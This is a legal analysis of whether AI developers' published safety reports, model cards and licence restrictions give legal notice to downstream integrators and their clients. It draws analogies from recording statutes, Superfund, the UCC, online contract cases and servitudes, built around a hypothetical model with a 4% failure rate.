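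Under section 205(c) of title 17 of the U.S. Code, a document recorded at the Copyright Office gives everyone constructive notice of its contents if it meets two conditions. The document must identify the work specifically enough that a reasonable search of the index, by title or registration number, would reveal it, and the work must be registered. So a rule that applies to everyone can still depend on an ordinary search for one particular work. According to the House report reproduced in the U.S. Code (2004), Congress wanted to clear up uncertainties in the earlier law. A developer could not get around the AI statutes by recording its safety report at the Copyright Office, because the system accepts documents pertaining to a copyright, and a 4% failure rate is unrelated to who owns the model.

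Trademark registration gives notice of less. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration as constructive notice of claim of ownership*, registration on the principal register is constructive notice of the owner's claim to the mark. A business has reason to search the register when it chooses a name, but registration gives it neither actual nor constructive notice of whether the goods sold under the mark are safe. Even a business with constructive notice of the owner's claim may owe no money for copying the mark. Under the U.S. Code's *Notice of registration*, an owner who does not display a notice of registration with the mark, such as the ® symbol, cannot recover profits or damages under the act unless the infringer had actual notice.

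The Federal Register, the daily journal in which federal agencies publish their rules, is the best example for a developer who thinks publication alone should count as notice. The U.S. Code's *Filing document as constructive notice* (2023) makes filing a document for publication there sufficient notice to anyone "subject to or affected by it," except where notice by publication is insufficient in law. In *State v. Alaska Land Title Ass'n* (1983), the Alaska Supreme Court held that a federal order published in the Register gave constructive notice about the land it affected, and a title insurer had to pay owners for a 17-foot strip they lost under the order. A search of deeds by owners' names would probably not turn up a federal order, so a strong enough statute can make publication count as notice even when the document is poorly indexed.

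Treating a public record as notice can also be very hard on people. In the spring of 1945 the Merrills, Idaho farmers, told the local agents of a federal crop insurer that they were sowing 400 of their 460 acres of wheat on land where they had already planted a winter crop. The agents said the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it in July, and the insurer refused to pay because a regulation published in February excluded the reseeded acres. Justice Frankfurter held in *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947) that the regulation bound the farmers whether or not they knew of it.

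Four justices dissented. Justice Jackson called it "an absurdity" to suppose that every insured farmer knew what the Register contained, and wrote that a farmer who read it all would have no time to plant.

*Merrill* gives a developer only limited support, because the regulation in that case was law, while a safety report is a company's account of its own product. Frankfurter compared the Register to the federal statute book, which everyone is presumed to know. The majority also assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay on the same facts. A developer relying on *Merrill* would be asking a court to treat it like the government, and no AI statute provides for that.

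Official recording sometimes gives notice only to certain people. The California Code of Civil Procedure's *Section 751.26* (2015) concerns lawsuits to re-establish destroyed land records. A notice filed under it counts, after three days, as notice to people who may bring such suits, but it is not constructive notice "to any other person or for any other purpose." A legislature could draft a similar limit so that a safety filing affected integrators but not their clients.

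### Contaminated land

Records of contaminated land are the closest comparison to a safety report because they can show a buyer that the land is dangerous, whereas deeds and trademarks show who owns something.

Suppose an old dry-cleaning shop leaked solvent into the soil. A cleanup removes most of it, and a state agency decides that the rest can stay as long as nobody drinks the groundwater. The owner signs an environmental covenant that forbids wells. Such a covenant is a recorded restriction on how present and future owners may use the land. About half the states have adopted the Uniform Environmental Covenants Act of 2003 in some form. The act requires the parties to record the covenant in every county where the land lies. For indexing, it treats the party entitled to enforce the covenant as a buyer, so an ordinary title search should find the covenant. A person who buys the land twenty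 years later must obey the restriction.

The covenant satisfies all four conditions. The uniform act requires it to state the restriction, but describing the contamination, how people could come into contact with it and the cleanup is optional. A later owner might therefore learn that wells are forbidden without learning exactly what is in the water, although the covenant must give the location of the agency's file on the cleanup.

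Federal law goes further by making a buyer's liability depend on whether it looked for the danger. The Superfund statute of 1980 makes the current owner of contaminated land liable for cleanup costs even if someone else caused the contamination. To use the innocent-buyer defence, the buyer must show under section 9601(35) of title 42 of the U.S. Code that it "did not know and had no reason to know" of the hazardous substance when it bought the land. To prove it had no reason to know, it must have made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. It must also cooperate with the cleanup, respect any land-use restrictions and take reasonable steps to contain any contamination found later.

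The Environmental Protection Agency sets out those inquiries in part 312 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A commercial buyer's environmental professional:

- interviews owners and occupants and inspects the site
- reads historical sources such as old maps and aerial photographs
- reviews federal, state, tribal and local government records, for some categories covering sites up to a mile away
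- identifies any gaps in the information and says whether they matter.

The buyer must also search for environmental cleanup liens and consider whether a low price might reflect contamination. The buyer must complete the inquiries within the year before the purchase and update the main parts if they are more than 180 days old. Someone buying a home for private use needs only an inspection and a title search that give no reason to look further.

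A commercial buyer that does not check the government records cannot prove that it had no reason to know, so it loses the defence. On the statute's wording, this is true even if the records would have shown nothing. Ordinary inquiry notice is less strict, because it covers only what an investigation would have found. A buyer that searches properly but misses a buried drum can still keep the defence, because the rules require a careful search and do not treat the buyer as knowing every fact on file.

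They also give the buyer a reason to search honestly. Since 2002, a buyer that discovers contamination can still buy the site and avoid owner liability if it made the inquiries, had no part in the contamination and handles the site with appropriate care. A similar AI rule would protect an integrator from liability if it read about the 4% failure rate and then required a person to approve each change.

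### Applying the conditions to AI filings

The transparency report fails the first condition because no statute makes it notice to strangers. New York General Business Law's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the developer to publish the report "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. That requirement governs how the developer displays the report but does not determine who counts as having read it. New York General Business Law's *Duties and obligations* (2026) leaves existing rights and remedies intact, in the same words as California's clause.

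Under section 1427(3) of New York's act, as published by the New York State Senate, nothing in the article prevents a large developer from arguing that someone else is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A developer could cite this provision when blaming an integrator that ignored a warning, but it only keeps that argument available and does not help prove that the integrator had notice. The provision also does not cover the client's $2 million loss, because that loss involves neither a catastrophic risk nor a critical safety incident.

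The report's subject matter is a closer fit, since it concerns the model the integrator is buying access to. The connection is weaker for a firm that downloads a fine-tuned copy, and weaker still for the client, which bought a records service and may not know which model the service uses.

Nothing resembling a recorder's index connects models to their reports, though an integrator that knows the model's name will probably find the report quickly. A recorder also keeps an independent copy of each document and reliably records its date. Without these, if the developer and the integrator disagree about what the web page showed on the day the integrator signed up, the best evidence may be the developer's own files.

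Whether a firm has good reason to search depends on what it is doing. A land purchase usually takes weeks and often involves a title company. On Amazon's marketplace, an engineer can start using a model with a single call, and a firm might switch models several times a year. Requiring a search each time someone tries out a model for summarising meetings would be excessive. A firm about to let a model edit client records without approval has a much better reason to read the disclosures first, and a negligence court could take that into account without any recording statute.

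New York's list of filers has the official standing that the report lacks, but it contains very little information. If the legislature amended section 1428 to make the list constructive notice of its contents to everyone, the law would treat an integrator as knowing that the developer had filed a disclosure statement, but not as knowing anything about the model.

*Briggs v. Ripley* does not establish that the list gives notice of the report, though a client might cite it because the list leads to the developer, then to the developer's website, and then to the report. The deed in that case already bound later buyers, and its own wording identified the lot. The list mentions neither a model nor a fault in one.

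### Claims to property and knowledge of danger

The integrator could object that these rules don't fit a case about damaged client records, because recording statutes settle competing claims to the same thing. Ann and Ben cannot both own the plot, so the law has to choose between them even if both acted honestly. A court in the client records case doesn't have to choose. It can find that the developer and the integrator were both careless, and in many states it can divide the loss between them.

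A deed also leaves less to judge than a safety disclosure does. Once the law treats Ben as knowing about Ann's deed, he knows that she owns the plot and has nothing left to assess. If the law treats an integrator as knowing the 4% figure, the integrator still has to decide whether the developer's tests resemble its own service and how many errors it can tolerate. The integrator also has more at stake, because it could owe its client far more than it paid for access to the model, while Ben loses only what he bought.

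The contaminated-land rules answer part of this objection, because they show that a legislature can make liability for a physical danger, and not just the outcome of an ownership dispute, depend on whether a business searched public records. But Congress had to create that link by statute, and the agency then had to specify which records to search, how recent the search must be and what professional help it requires. A court could not reasonably infer a comparable system from a requirement to post a report on a website.

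Superfund also differs from negligence law in that a landowner is liable for the cleanup from the start, and the search helps establish an innocent-buyer defence. In a negligence suit, the client must first prove that the integrator failed to take reasonable care. Superfund covers cleanup costs and damage to natural resources, but people made ill by the solvent have to sue under other law. The way commercial land buyers search may still be useful in an AI case as an example of how careful businesses investigate a risky purchase.

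A developer should be wary of relying on the comparison, because under Superfund a buyer's failure to search does not release earlier owners from liability. Section 9601(35) expressly preserves their liability, although a court may later divide the costs among those responsible. It also denies the defence to an owner who learned of the contamination while owning the land and sold it without telling the buyer. By analogy, the fine-tuner that removed the developer's warning would be in a worse position than the firm that downloaded the fine-tuned model, and the developer would still be responsible for the fault it built in.

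## What does commercial law count as notice to a buyer?

The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that every state has enacted at least in part, generally treats a firm as having notice of what has reached it or what its own people know. For some purchasers, it expressly provides that a public filing is not notice. The UCC governs many of the deals in which businesses buy laptops, take cheques or restock a warehouse. These businesses often have only minutes to search records, whereas a land buyer usually has weeks. Much access to AI models falls outside the UCC, so a court may be able to apply these rules to an integrator only by analogy.

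### Messages that reach the firm

Under section 1-202, the UCC definition of notice described earlier, a notification can count even if nobody reads it. In the West Virginia Code's version, a firm receives a notification when it comes to the firm's attention, or when someone delivers it in a reasonable form to the office through which the firm made the contract or to another address the firm holds out for such messages. The integrator in the worked case has no contract with the developer. But if it advertises an address for safety notices and the developer emails the 4% figure there, the integrator has notice even if nobody opens the email.

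A firm has notice of a notification only if it has received it, and posting the figure on a website does not deliver it to any particular firm. Under section 1-202(d), a developer can "notify" a firm by taking reasonable steps to inform it, whether or not the firm learns of the notification, but that does not show that the firm received it. A general posting is also hard to see as a step towards informing a firm the developer has never heard of. The developer knows the reseller and could email it, but that would not ordinarily give notice to the reseller's customers.

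### The engineer and the purchasing manager

Suppose an engineer at the integrator reads the developer's model card, including the 4% figure, in March. In June, a purchasing manager who has never seen the card buys access to the model. Under section 1-202(f), the integrator has notice for the June purchase once the figure reaches the manager, as the individual conducting the transaction, or once it would have reached the manager if the firm had exercised due diligence. A firm exercises due diligence if it has reasonable routines for passing on significant information and reasonably complies with them.

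An older version of the UCC's official comments, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, gives the example of a clerk in Department A. What the clerk learns affects a deal in Department B only once the person handling that deal has been told, or should have been. Employees need to pass information on only if that is part of their regular duties, or if they have reason to know of the deal and that the information would materially affect it. Whether the engineer's knowledge counts as notice to the firm therefore depends heavily on the engineer's role.

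| The engineer's position | Does the integrator have notice when it buys? |
|---|---|
| Vets models for the purchasing team | Yes, if a reasonable routine would have got the figure to the manager by June |
| Works on something else and has not heard about the purchase | Probably not |
| Works on something else, but knows about the purchase and that the figure matters to it | Probably yes |
| Buys the access personally, by making the first call on a cloud marketplace | Yes, because the engineer is conducting the transaction |

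The situation in the last row may become the most common as marketplaces let engineers buy access without going through a purchasing department. A firm with separate departments cannot protect itself by having no routines for sharing information, because the test is what reasonable routines would have achieved. But section 1-202(f) only covers how information passes within a firm. If nobody at the integrator opened the model card, there is nothing to pass on, and the UCC definition gives the firm no reason to open it, though negligence law might.

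The older UCC text left open when notice might lapse, a problem lawyers call forgotten notice, and the current section does not mention it. If an engineer read the card two years before the purchase and then forgot it, a court would have no clear answer on whether that still counted as notice.

### How a financing statement warns lenders

Article 9 of the UCC, which covers secured loans, does give a public filing legal effect against some people who were not party to the loan. Suppose a bank lends money to a dealer in computer servers and takes a security interest in the dealer's inventory, which lets the bank seize the servers if the dealer defaults. The bank then files a financing statement with a state office. The statement identifies the debtor, the secured party and the property, according to the Washington State Legislature. Filing is the most common way to "perfect" a security interest,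 according to the Florida Legislature (2001), and perfection gives the bank priority over other creditors with an interest in the same property.

A second lender can search the filings under the dealer's name, find the bank and ask how much the dealer owes. If it lends without searching, it will still usually rank behind the bank. The statement can be very short because a lender knows which name to search and what to ask next. An integrator can also find a developer's name on New York's list of filers, but the developer has no duty to answer the integrator's questions.

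A customer who buys one server from the dealer faces much less risk. Under section 9-320(a), in the New York State Senate's *Buyer of Goods* (2014), a buyer in the ordinary course of business takes the goods free of a security interest its seller created, even if the buyer knows about it. According to the official comment, as reproduced by the Maine Legislature, the buyer loses this protection only if it also knows that the sale violates the secured party's rights. A customer who knows that a bank finances the dealer is therefore protected, unless the customer also knows that the bank has forbidden the dealer to sell that particular server. This rule suits the bank too, since it expects the dealer to repay the loan by selling stock.

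The protection in section 9-320(a) can fail further down a chain of sales. LexisNexis' *In Recent Florida Case, BIOCOB Loses To Equipment Financer* (2017) gives the example of an appliance dealer, with a bank loan secured by its inventory, that wrongfully sells the whole inventory to a second dealer, which then sells to consumers. The section does not protect these consumers because the bank's interest was created by the first dealer, not by the dealer that sold to them. They could lose their appliances because of a loan to a company they never dealt with.

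Section 9-320(a) removes only the bank's claim to the server. It has no effect on whether the server overheats, so it gives an integrator no basis for "taking free" of the developer's warning in the same way.

### Purchasers who need not search the filings

For some kinds of property, the UCC goes further and provides that filing is not notice. Promissory notes are the oldest example. In the typical case described in the official comment, as reproduced by the D.C. Council, someone signs a note to pay for goods that never arrive. The signer can refuse to pay the seller, but has to pay a holder in due course, meaning someone who took the note from the seller for value, in good faith and without notice of the problem. Under section 3-302(b), as published by the Illinois General Assembly, a public filing or recording is not "of itself" notice of a defence or claim, so a purchaser who actually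 read the filing and learned of the problem could still have notice.

Under a similar rule in section 8-105(e), a financing statement is not notice of an adverse claim to shares, bonds or other financial assets, meaning a claim that a transfer violated someone's property rights. The New York State Senate's *Notice of Adverse Claim* (2014) includes an exception that refers to section 9-516(e). Under section 9-331(c), as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, an Article 9 filing is not notice to protected purchasers of notes, securities and documents of title such as warehouse receipts.

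The UCC's sponsors repeated the rule in 2022, when they added Article 12 on controllable electronic records, a category that includes some virtual currencies. New York's version, *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible* (New York State Senate, 2025), took effect on 3 June 2026. Under section 12-104(h), a financing statement is not notice of a property claim in such a record. The North Carolina General Assembly has added Article 12 purchasers to its section 9-331. Downloadable model weights probably do not qualify as controllable electronic records, because anyone with a copy can use them and nobody has exclusive control. Still, Article 12 shows that lawmakers did not assume everyone would search public filings when they wrote rules for a new digital asset.

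A registry of stolen securities can give notice to firms that fail to check it. Federal securities law requires brokers and banks to check the registry in certain circumstances. Under section 8-105(a)(3), as the official comment from the D.C. Council explains, an institution that skips a required check and takes a listed security has notice that it was stolen. A federal appeals court reached the same result under the earlier text in *First National Bank of Cicero v. Lewco Securities* (1988). This is the best commercial precedent for a developer arguing that an unread document gives notice, but the comment limits the rule to cases where another statute or regulation explicitly requires an investigation. None of the three state AI laws requires an integrator to read a transparency report.

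Even without a duty to check, a purchaser has notice under section 8-105 if it is aware of facts indicating a significant probability of an adverse claim and deliberately avoids finding out more. According to the comment, this test applies to the people who conducted the purchase, but an organisation may also be avoiding information if it stops information from reaching them. By analogy, an integrator that told its engineers to keep model cards away from the purchasing team would find it hard to claim ignorance. Simply failing to think of the model card would not count as deliberate avoidance.

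### Does fast trade justify the same rule for AI?

These rules keep trade quick. A bank that processes thousands of cheques cannot look up every signer. A lender that accepts a promissory note as security can protect itself by taking possession of it, so it makes sense for the lender to bear the risk if it relies on a filing instead.

Part of this argument fits AI models, at least for the casual trials discussed earlier. But the integrator in the worked case chooses a model once and then runs 50 jobs a day on it. Over a year's 18,250 jobs, even an hour spent on the report would add only about 0.2 seconds per job. The client whose records are at risk also can't do anything equivalent to taking possession of the note.

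Like the land statutes, the filing rules settle competing claims to property, not whether a machine is safe. The official comments to Article 1 distinguish good faith, which requires honesty and fair dealing, from ordinary care, so a purchaser can act in good faith and still be careless. An integrator could use sections 3-302(b), 8-105(e) and 9-331(c) to show that American law has no general principle that a public filing is notice to everyone, but those sections would not show that the integrator had no need to read about a known danger.

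### Examining goods before buying them

Warranty law bears more directly on defects. According to the account that the D.C. Council publishes, express warranties rest on the parts of a particular deal that the parties negotiated, while implied warranties arise from the situation unless the seller clearly excludes them. The main implied warranty, merchantability, requires goods from a merchant to be fit for their ordinary purposes. If the reseller sells the integrator a server with the model installed, and a court treats the whole package as goods, a records assistant that alters files without permission might well breach this warranty.

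The integrator could lose the implied warranty by examining the package first. Under section 2-316(3)(b), in FindLaw's *California Code, Commercial Code*, a buyer who examined the goods as fully as it wished, or refused to examine them, has no implied warranty about defects that an examination ought to have revealed. The provision also covers examining a "sample or model", where "model" means a specimen of the goods. Examination happens before the contract. A buyer's later check that the seller has delivered what it promised is "inspection", as the D.C. Council's comment explains, and has different consequences.

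Whether an examination ought to reveal a fault depends partly on its length. If each run has an independent 4% chance of exceeding the model's permissions, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, or about 34% for a ten-run demonstration and 87% for a fifty-run trial. An integrator that watched only a short demonstration could plausibly argue that the examination should not have been expected to reveal the fault. That argument would be much weaker after a long trial with proper logs.

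Under official comment 8 to section 2-316, a buyer has "refused to examine" the goods only if the seller demanded that the buyer examine them; leaving them on display is not enough. This follows partly from the wording, since a buyer cannot refuse a request the seller never made. By making the demand, the seller also tells the buyer that the buyer is taking the risk of whatever the examination would reveal. Otherwise, a busy buyer might assume that the seller was accepting responsibility for the goods.

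A report posted online falls well short of this. The developer has published information without asking the integrator to do anything, and reading a description of the model is different from examining the goods. A link to the report in the footer of an invoice would not be enough either. The reseller could get closer by writing to the integrator before the sale, asking it to test the model on sample records, and explaining that the integrator would bear the risk of faults such a test should reveal.

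The comment also gives the seller an argument about causation. If a buyer unreasonably fails to examine goods before using them, a court may find that the buyer's conduct, rather than the breach of warranty, caused the injury. The reseller could make this argument against an integrator that let the model edit client records without testing it first, but it would not show that the integrator had notice of the 4% figure.

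Many sellers will not need the examination rule. According to the comment reproduced by LegalFix, words such as "as is" ordinarily mean that the buyer takes the entire risk as to quality. Developers already use such terms with their direct customers.

### Warranty claims against a developer with no contract

The integrator's warranties come from the reseller, because the reseller sold it the package. To claim under an implied warranty from the developer, the integrator has to overcome the requirement of privity (a direct contract between the two). States differ, and many still require privity when the buyer's loss is only financial.

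Section 2-318 of the UCC relaxes the privity requirement for some people outside the contract, and it offers states three versions. The narrowest covers the buyer's family, household and guests, and the middle one covers any natural person whom the goods could reasonably be expected to affect. Both are limited to personal injury. The broadest covers any person, including a company, and also applies to other kinds of harm. New York's version protects only natural persons who suffer personal injury, so it would not help a corporate client that lost $2 million worth of records. California never enacted section 2-318.

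A broad version may still give the client very little. The D.C. Council's equivalent provision for leased goods extends a warranty to anyone who may reasonably be expected to use or be affected by the goods and is injured by a breach. But a disclaimer that is effective against the lessee is also effective against that person. If a similar rule applied to the developer's sale to the reseller, an "as is" clause in that contract could defeat the client's warranty claim even if the client had no notice of the clause, because the client would be relying on a warranty made to the reseller and would be bound by its limits. A negligence claim does not depend on the warranty in this way.

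### When access to a model is not a sale of goods

Article 2, which contains the warranty rules, applies to transactions in goods. A firm that uses a hosted model over the internet receives no goods, and its contract looks more like one for a service or a licence. The Permanent Editorial Board's *Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2025) explains that Article 1 rules apply only where another UCC article governs the transaction. Section 1-202 therefore does not apply automatically to a contract for hosted access, though the comments allow courts to extend a statute's policies by analogy.

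The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* define a hybrid transaction as a single deal that combines a sale of goods with services, a lease of other goods, or a sale, lease or licence of something else. If the goods do not predominate, only the Article 2 provisions that relate primarily to the goods apply. For example, if a $40,000 server came with $200,000 of hosted model access in a state that has enacted the amendments, the server would probably carry Article 2 warranties, while other law would govern the access. If the goods predominate, Article 2 applies to the transaction, but other law can still apply to the parts that are not a sale of goods.

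Courts have struggled for decades to decide whether software counts as goods. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods and compared it to music on a compact disc. In *Conwell v. Gray Loon Outdoor Marketing* (2009), the Supreme Court of Indiana treated a custom-built website as a service. *Not So Good* recounts that the UCC's sponsors once planned a separate Article 2B for computer information. The American Law Institute withdrew, and the proposal became a freestanding uniform act. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, so most states still have no dedicated statute.

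In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. This was an early ruling in a tort case, so it does not settle whether a hosted model counts as goods under Article 2.

A court could borrow UCC section 1-202(f) fairly easily, because information moves between engineers and managers in much the same way whether the firm is buying a server or a subscription. Section 2-316(3)(b) would need more adjustment, because a hosted model can change after the buyer has tested it. A trial in June may reveal little about the version that edits a client's records in October.

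## Can a published use restriction bind a firm that never agreed to it?

A use restriction generally binds only the firms that agreed to it, even if it is published. Copyright could in principle extend a restriction to other firms, but model weights may not be copyrightable. Land law can hold a buyer to a restriction merely because the buyer knew about it, but courts have mostly refused to apply that rule to goods. That leaves contracts, which don't bind later firms if one firm in the chain leaves the restriction out of its agreement with the next.

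A warning gives factual information, such as the 4% failure rate in the worked case, and its accuracy doesn't depend on who reads it. A restriction is meant to forbid something, so its legal force depends on whether its author has any power over the reader. Anyone can put up a "Thin ice" sign beside a lake, and skaters would be wise to heed it, but a "No skating" sign has legal force only if its author has some right over the lake or the skaters. California's SB 53 requires developers to list a model's generally applicable use restrictions in the transparency report, but it does not require readers to obey them.

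Suppose the developer in the worked case releases its weights under a licence that forbids letting the model change records without a person's approval. The licence also requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restriction. The fine-tuner posts its modified version without the licence or the warning, and the integrator downloads that version.

### Agreeing to terms online

A firm can agree to terms without reading them, but it has to do something that reasonably signals agreement. On a website, a clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or press a button marked "I agree". A browsewrap links to the terms somewhere on the site, with a statement that anyone who uses the site accepts them. A sign-in wrap falls in between, with a notice that pressing a button such as "Subscribe" means accepting the linked terms. According to Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design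 and Context* (2026), courts often enforce clickwraps but are more reluctant to enforce browsewraps.

In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded a free program by clicking a "Download" button. The page mentioned licence terms only below the part they could see on the screen. A federal appeals court held that they had not agreed to the terms, because a reasonably careful user would not have known the terms existed.

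The link was easier to find in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). The bookseller cancelled Kevin Nguyen's order for two discounted tablets. Its website linked to its terms at the bottom of every page, close to the buttons he pressed to check out. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, still held that he had not agreed to the terms, because a link near the buttons was not enough when nothing told him that buying meant accepting them.

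Sign-in wraps produce the closest cases. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks* (2026), a divided Eleventh Circuit refused to hold a video subscriber to terms behind a small grey link. The page said that subscribing meant agreeing to the terms, but this notice sat below two large red buttons amid other text. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage* (2026), the Sixth Circuit held a man to terms on a mortgage site, where the notice appeared immediately below the buttons and the link was blue. The court called visibility a close question. Proskauer notes that the two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because the pages differed and the courts applied state contract law.

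The Ninth Circuit is strict about when online terms bind users. In *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), it refused to enforce the arbitration clause of a site whose terms enrolled people in a monthly subscription when they paid for an answer to a question. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* explains that the site had neither given reasonably conspicuous notice nor obtained an unambiguous sign of agreement. Judge Bybee, dissenting in a similar case, predicted that "minor differences between websites will yield opposite results", and Goldman, in *The Ninth Circuit's Flood of TOS Formation Cases*, thinks that later rulings support him. A developer that wants certainty should therefore use a clickwrap.

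These cases all involve people who used the company's own website. The integrator downloaded the model from the fine-tuner and may never have seen the developer's page, so even a perfectly designed page would not show that the integrator agreed to anything.

### Why knowing the terms may not be enough

The developer's best precedent for treating knowledge as agreement is *Register.com v. Verio* (2004). Verio collected contact details from Register.com's database every day and saw the conditions of use with the results of each query. A federal appeals court held that Verio had accepted those conditions because it knew them and kept taking the data.

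Under this reasoning, the licence could bind a fine-tuner that reads it on the developer's page and then downloads the weights from there. The reasoning is much weaker against an integrator that reads the licence but gets the model from the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner has offered the model without the restriction, so the integrator's download does not naturally signal agreement with the developer.

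Even someone dealing directly with a company can know about terms without accepting them. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI* (2026), which Proskauer also discusses, users of a financial app pressed "Continue" on a screen that linked to its terms. A Pennsylvania federal court held that pressing the button did not bind them to the terms, because the screen did not say what action would count as agreement. Two of the users later clicked "I agree" on a new screen, and the court put their claims on hold for arbitration.

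Terms packed with a product can fail to bind the buyer for the same reason. Sony printed arbitration terms on a sheet titled "Limited Warranty" and packed it with its televisions. National Law Review's *Is Your TV Watching You?* reports that in November 2026 a federal court in California held that buyers had not accepted those terms by staying silent and using their televisions. A restriction in a text file that comes with model weights could meet the same objection if nothing tells the person downloading them that using the model means agreeing to the restriction.

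Companies can more easily bind existing customers to new terms. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email* describes a ruling that an email about new terms put two users of Tile, a tracking service, on inquiry notice. One said the email had gone to spam and the other said they had never seen it, but both had given Tile an email address when they registered. The developer has no such relationship with firms that download the fine-tuner's version.

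Whether the fine-tuner itself is bound will often depend on where it got the weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that Meta makes people click to accept its terms before downloading Llama models from the official source. But others regularly re-upload open-weight models with the terms changed or missing. A fine-tuner that clicked to accept is bound by the developer's licence, while one that found an unlabelled copy elsewhere probably is not.

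### Copyright licences and the doubt about weights

Anyone who copies a work protected by copyright generally needs permission, even if they have never dealt with its owner. A licence can limit that permission, and a firm that goes outside those limits infringes copyright whether or not it made a contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) applied this idea to free software. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project that made software for model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the credits and description of changes that the licence required. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract. A federal appeals court disagreed, because the licence gave permission to copy and distribute the files only on condition that users met those requirements.

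If model weights had copyright protection, the fine-tuner's position would resemble Katzer's. The licence allowed the fine-tuner to distribute a modified version only with the restriction attached, but the fine-tuner left it out. The integrator might also infringe by downloading an unauthorised copy, since copyright infringement does not require knowledge.

The rule about human approval is harder to enforce through copyright, because letting a model edit records doesn't involve copying the model. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that players of an online game had breached its terms by using bots but had not infringed copyright, because the ban on bots was not closely enough connected to the rights that copyright gives an owner. A developer could try to get around this by writing that any misuse ends the firm's permission to make further copies.

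All of this depends on weights being copyrightable, and Henderson and Lemley think they probably are not in most cases. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. American copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably purely functional.

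Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. It does protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, but they argue that weights differ because object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote. They are also sceptical that developers could claim weights as a compilation of training data, because developers gather most of that data automatically and own little of it. Copyright is more likely to protect the software that runs a model, but a firm can usually run the same weights with different software. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also doubt that copyright protects weights but note that there is no settled precedent.

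Federal copyright law can also override a state-law contract claim that would create a right too similar to copyright. Courts disagree about how far this override extends. Henderson and Lemley think restrictions on harmful uses are more likely to survive than bans on building competing models, because restrictions on harmful uses are meant to prevent harm rather than control copying. The developer's approval rule should be among the safer restrictions. But Henderson and Lemley warn that one federal judge in California has taken a broader view of this override, which could threaten even restrictions on harmful uses.

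### Restrictions attached to land and goods

A developer without copyright might argue that its restriction binds later owners of the model. Lawyers call this kind of restriction on property a servitude.

The leading case is *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), about the garden in London's Leicester Square. Tulk sold it in 1808 to a buyer who promised to keep it free of buildings. It later passed to Moxhay, who wanted to build there. His deed contained no such promise, but he admitted he had known about the earlier one. Lord Cottenham stopped him from building. Otherwise, the first buyer could have paid a low price for restricted land and sold it the next day for more, free of the restriction.

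The buyer in *Tulk* had promised nothing but was bound because he knew of the restriction, a result that seems to favour developers. But Tulk still owned houses around the square, and later English courts treated such ownership as essential. In 1914, one court refused to let London County Council enforce a building restriction against a later owner because the council had no nearby land that would benefit. American courts have been less consistent on this point. A developer that has released its weights has no neighbouring property for the restriction to protect, although misuse may damage its reputation.

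Courts have been much less willing to let restrictions on goods bind later buyers. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. Impression Products bought empties from those customers, refilled them and resold them. The Supreme Court held that selling a cartridge ended Lexmark's patent rights in it, even if the restriction was clear and lawful. Lexmark might still be able to sue its customers for breach of contract, but it could not sue Impression Products for patent infringement.

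*Lexmark* concerned patents on physical goods, and a free download of weights is not obviously a sale, so a court could apply the decision to models only by analogy. But the practical concern is similar. In "The New Servitudes" (2008), Molly Shaffer Van Houweling examined licences that attach restrictions to software and other works, and was concerned partly about the effort people would have to spend finding out which restrictions came with each thing they acquired. A land buyer can check a county record for restrictions on a single plot. An integrator choosing among hundreds of modified models would have to trace each one back to its original developer and read every licence along the way.

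According to Henderson and Lemley, courts have occasionally accepted restrictions that travel with a particular copy of software, but they dislike attempts to control things the restricting party does not own. If nobody owns rights in the weights, a servitude may have nothing to attach to. Knowing about the developer's restriction would therefore probably not bind the fine-tuner under *Tulk*, and the integrator would be even less likely to be bound.

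### Passing the terms down a chain

Some licences are designed to create a new contract each time a model is passed on. OpenRAIL-M, a licence from the BigScience research project, requires anyone who distributes a model or a modified version to include the use restrictions as enforceable terms in the agreement with the next recipient. If every firm does this, each has promised to follow the restrictions, even though few have dealt with the developer.

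The chain fails in the worked case because the fine-tuner left the terms out. The fine-tuner has broken its own promise, assuming it accepted the licence, but that doesn't bind the integrator. If the integrator passes the model to another firm, that firm doesn't become bound either.

The developer can sue the fine-tuner for breach, but may have trouble showing what it lost. The client suffered the $2 million loss, and the developer would bear it only if the client made the developer pay. The developer would also have to show that the integrator would have followed the restriction if given it. Henderson and Lemley found in early 2025 that developers had suspended some accounts, but none had tried to enforce its terms with monetary penalties or a court order.

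They are also wary of policymakers relying on such terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models, but courts have not yet tested whether such terms are enforceable. A legislature that wants to ban a dangerous use for everyone can do so directly.

### Suing on somebody else's contract

A person outside a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary. California's test comes from *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), in which an employee sued the company that ran her employer's payroll. She had to show that she would benefit from the contract, that a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, and that letting her sue was consistent with their aims and reasonable expectations. She lost because the main purpose of hiring the payroll company was to help the employer.

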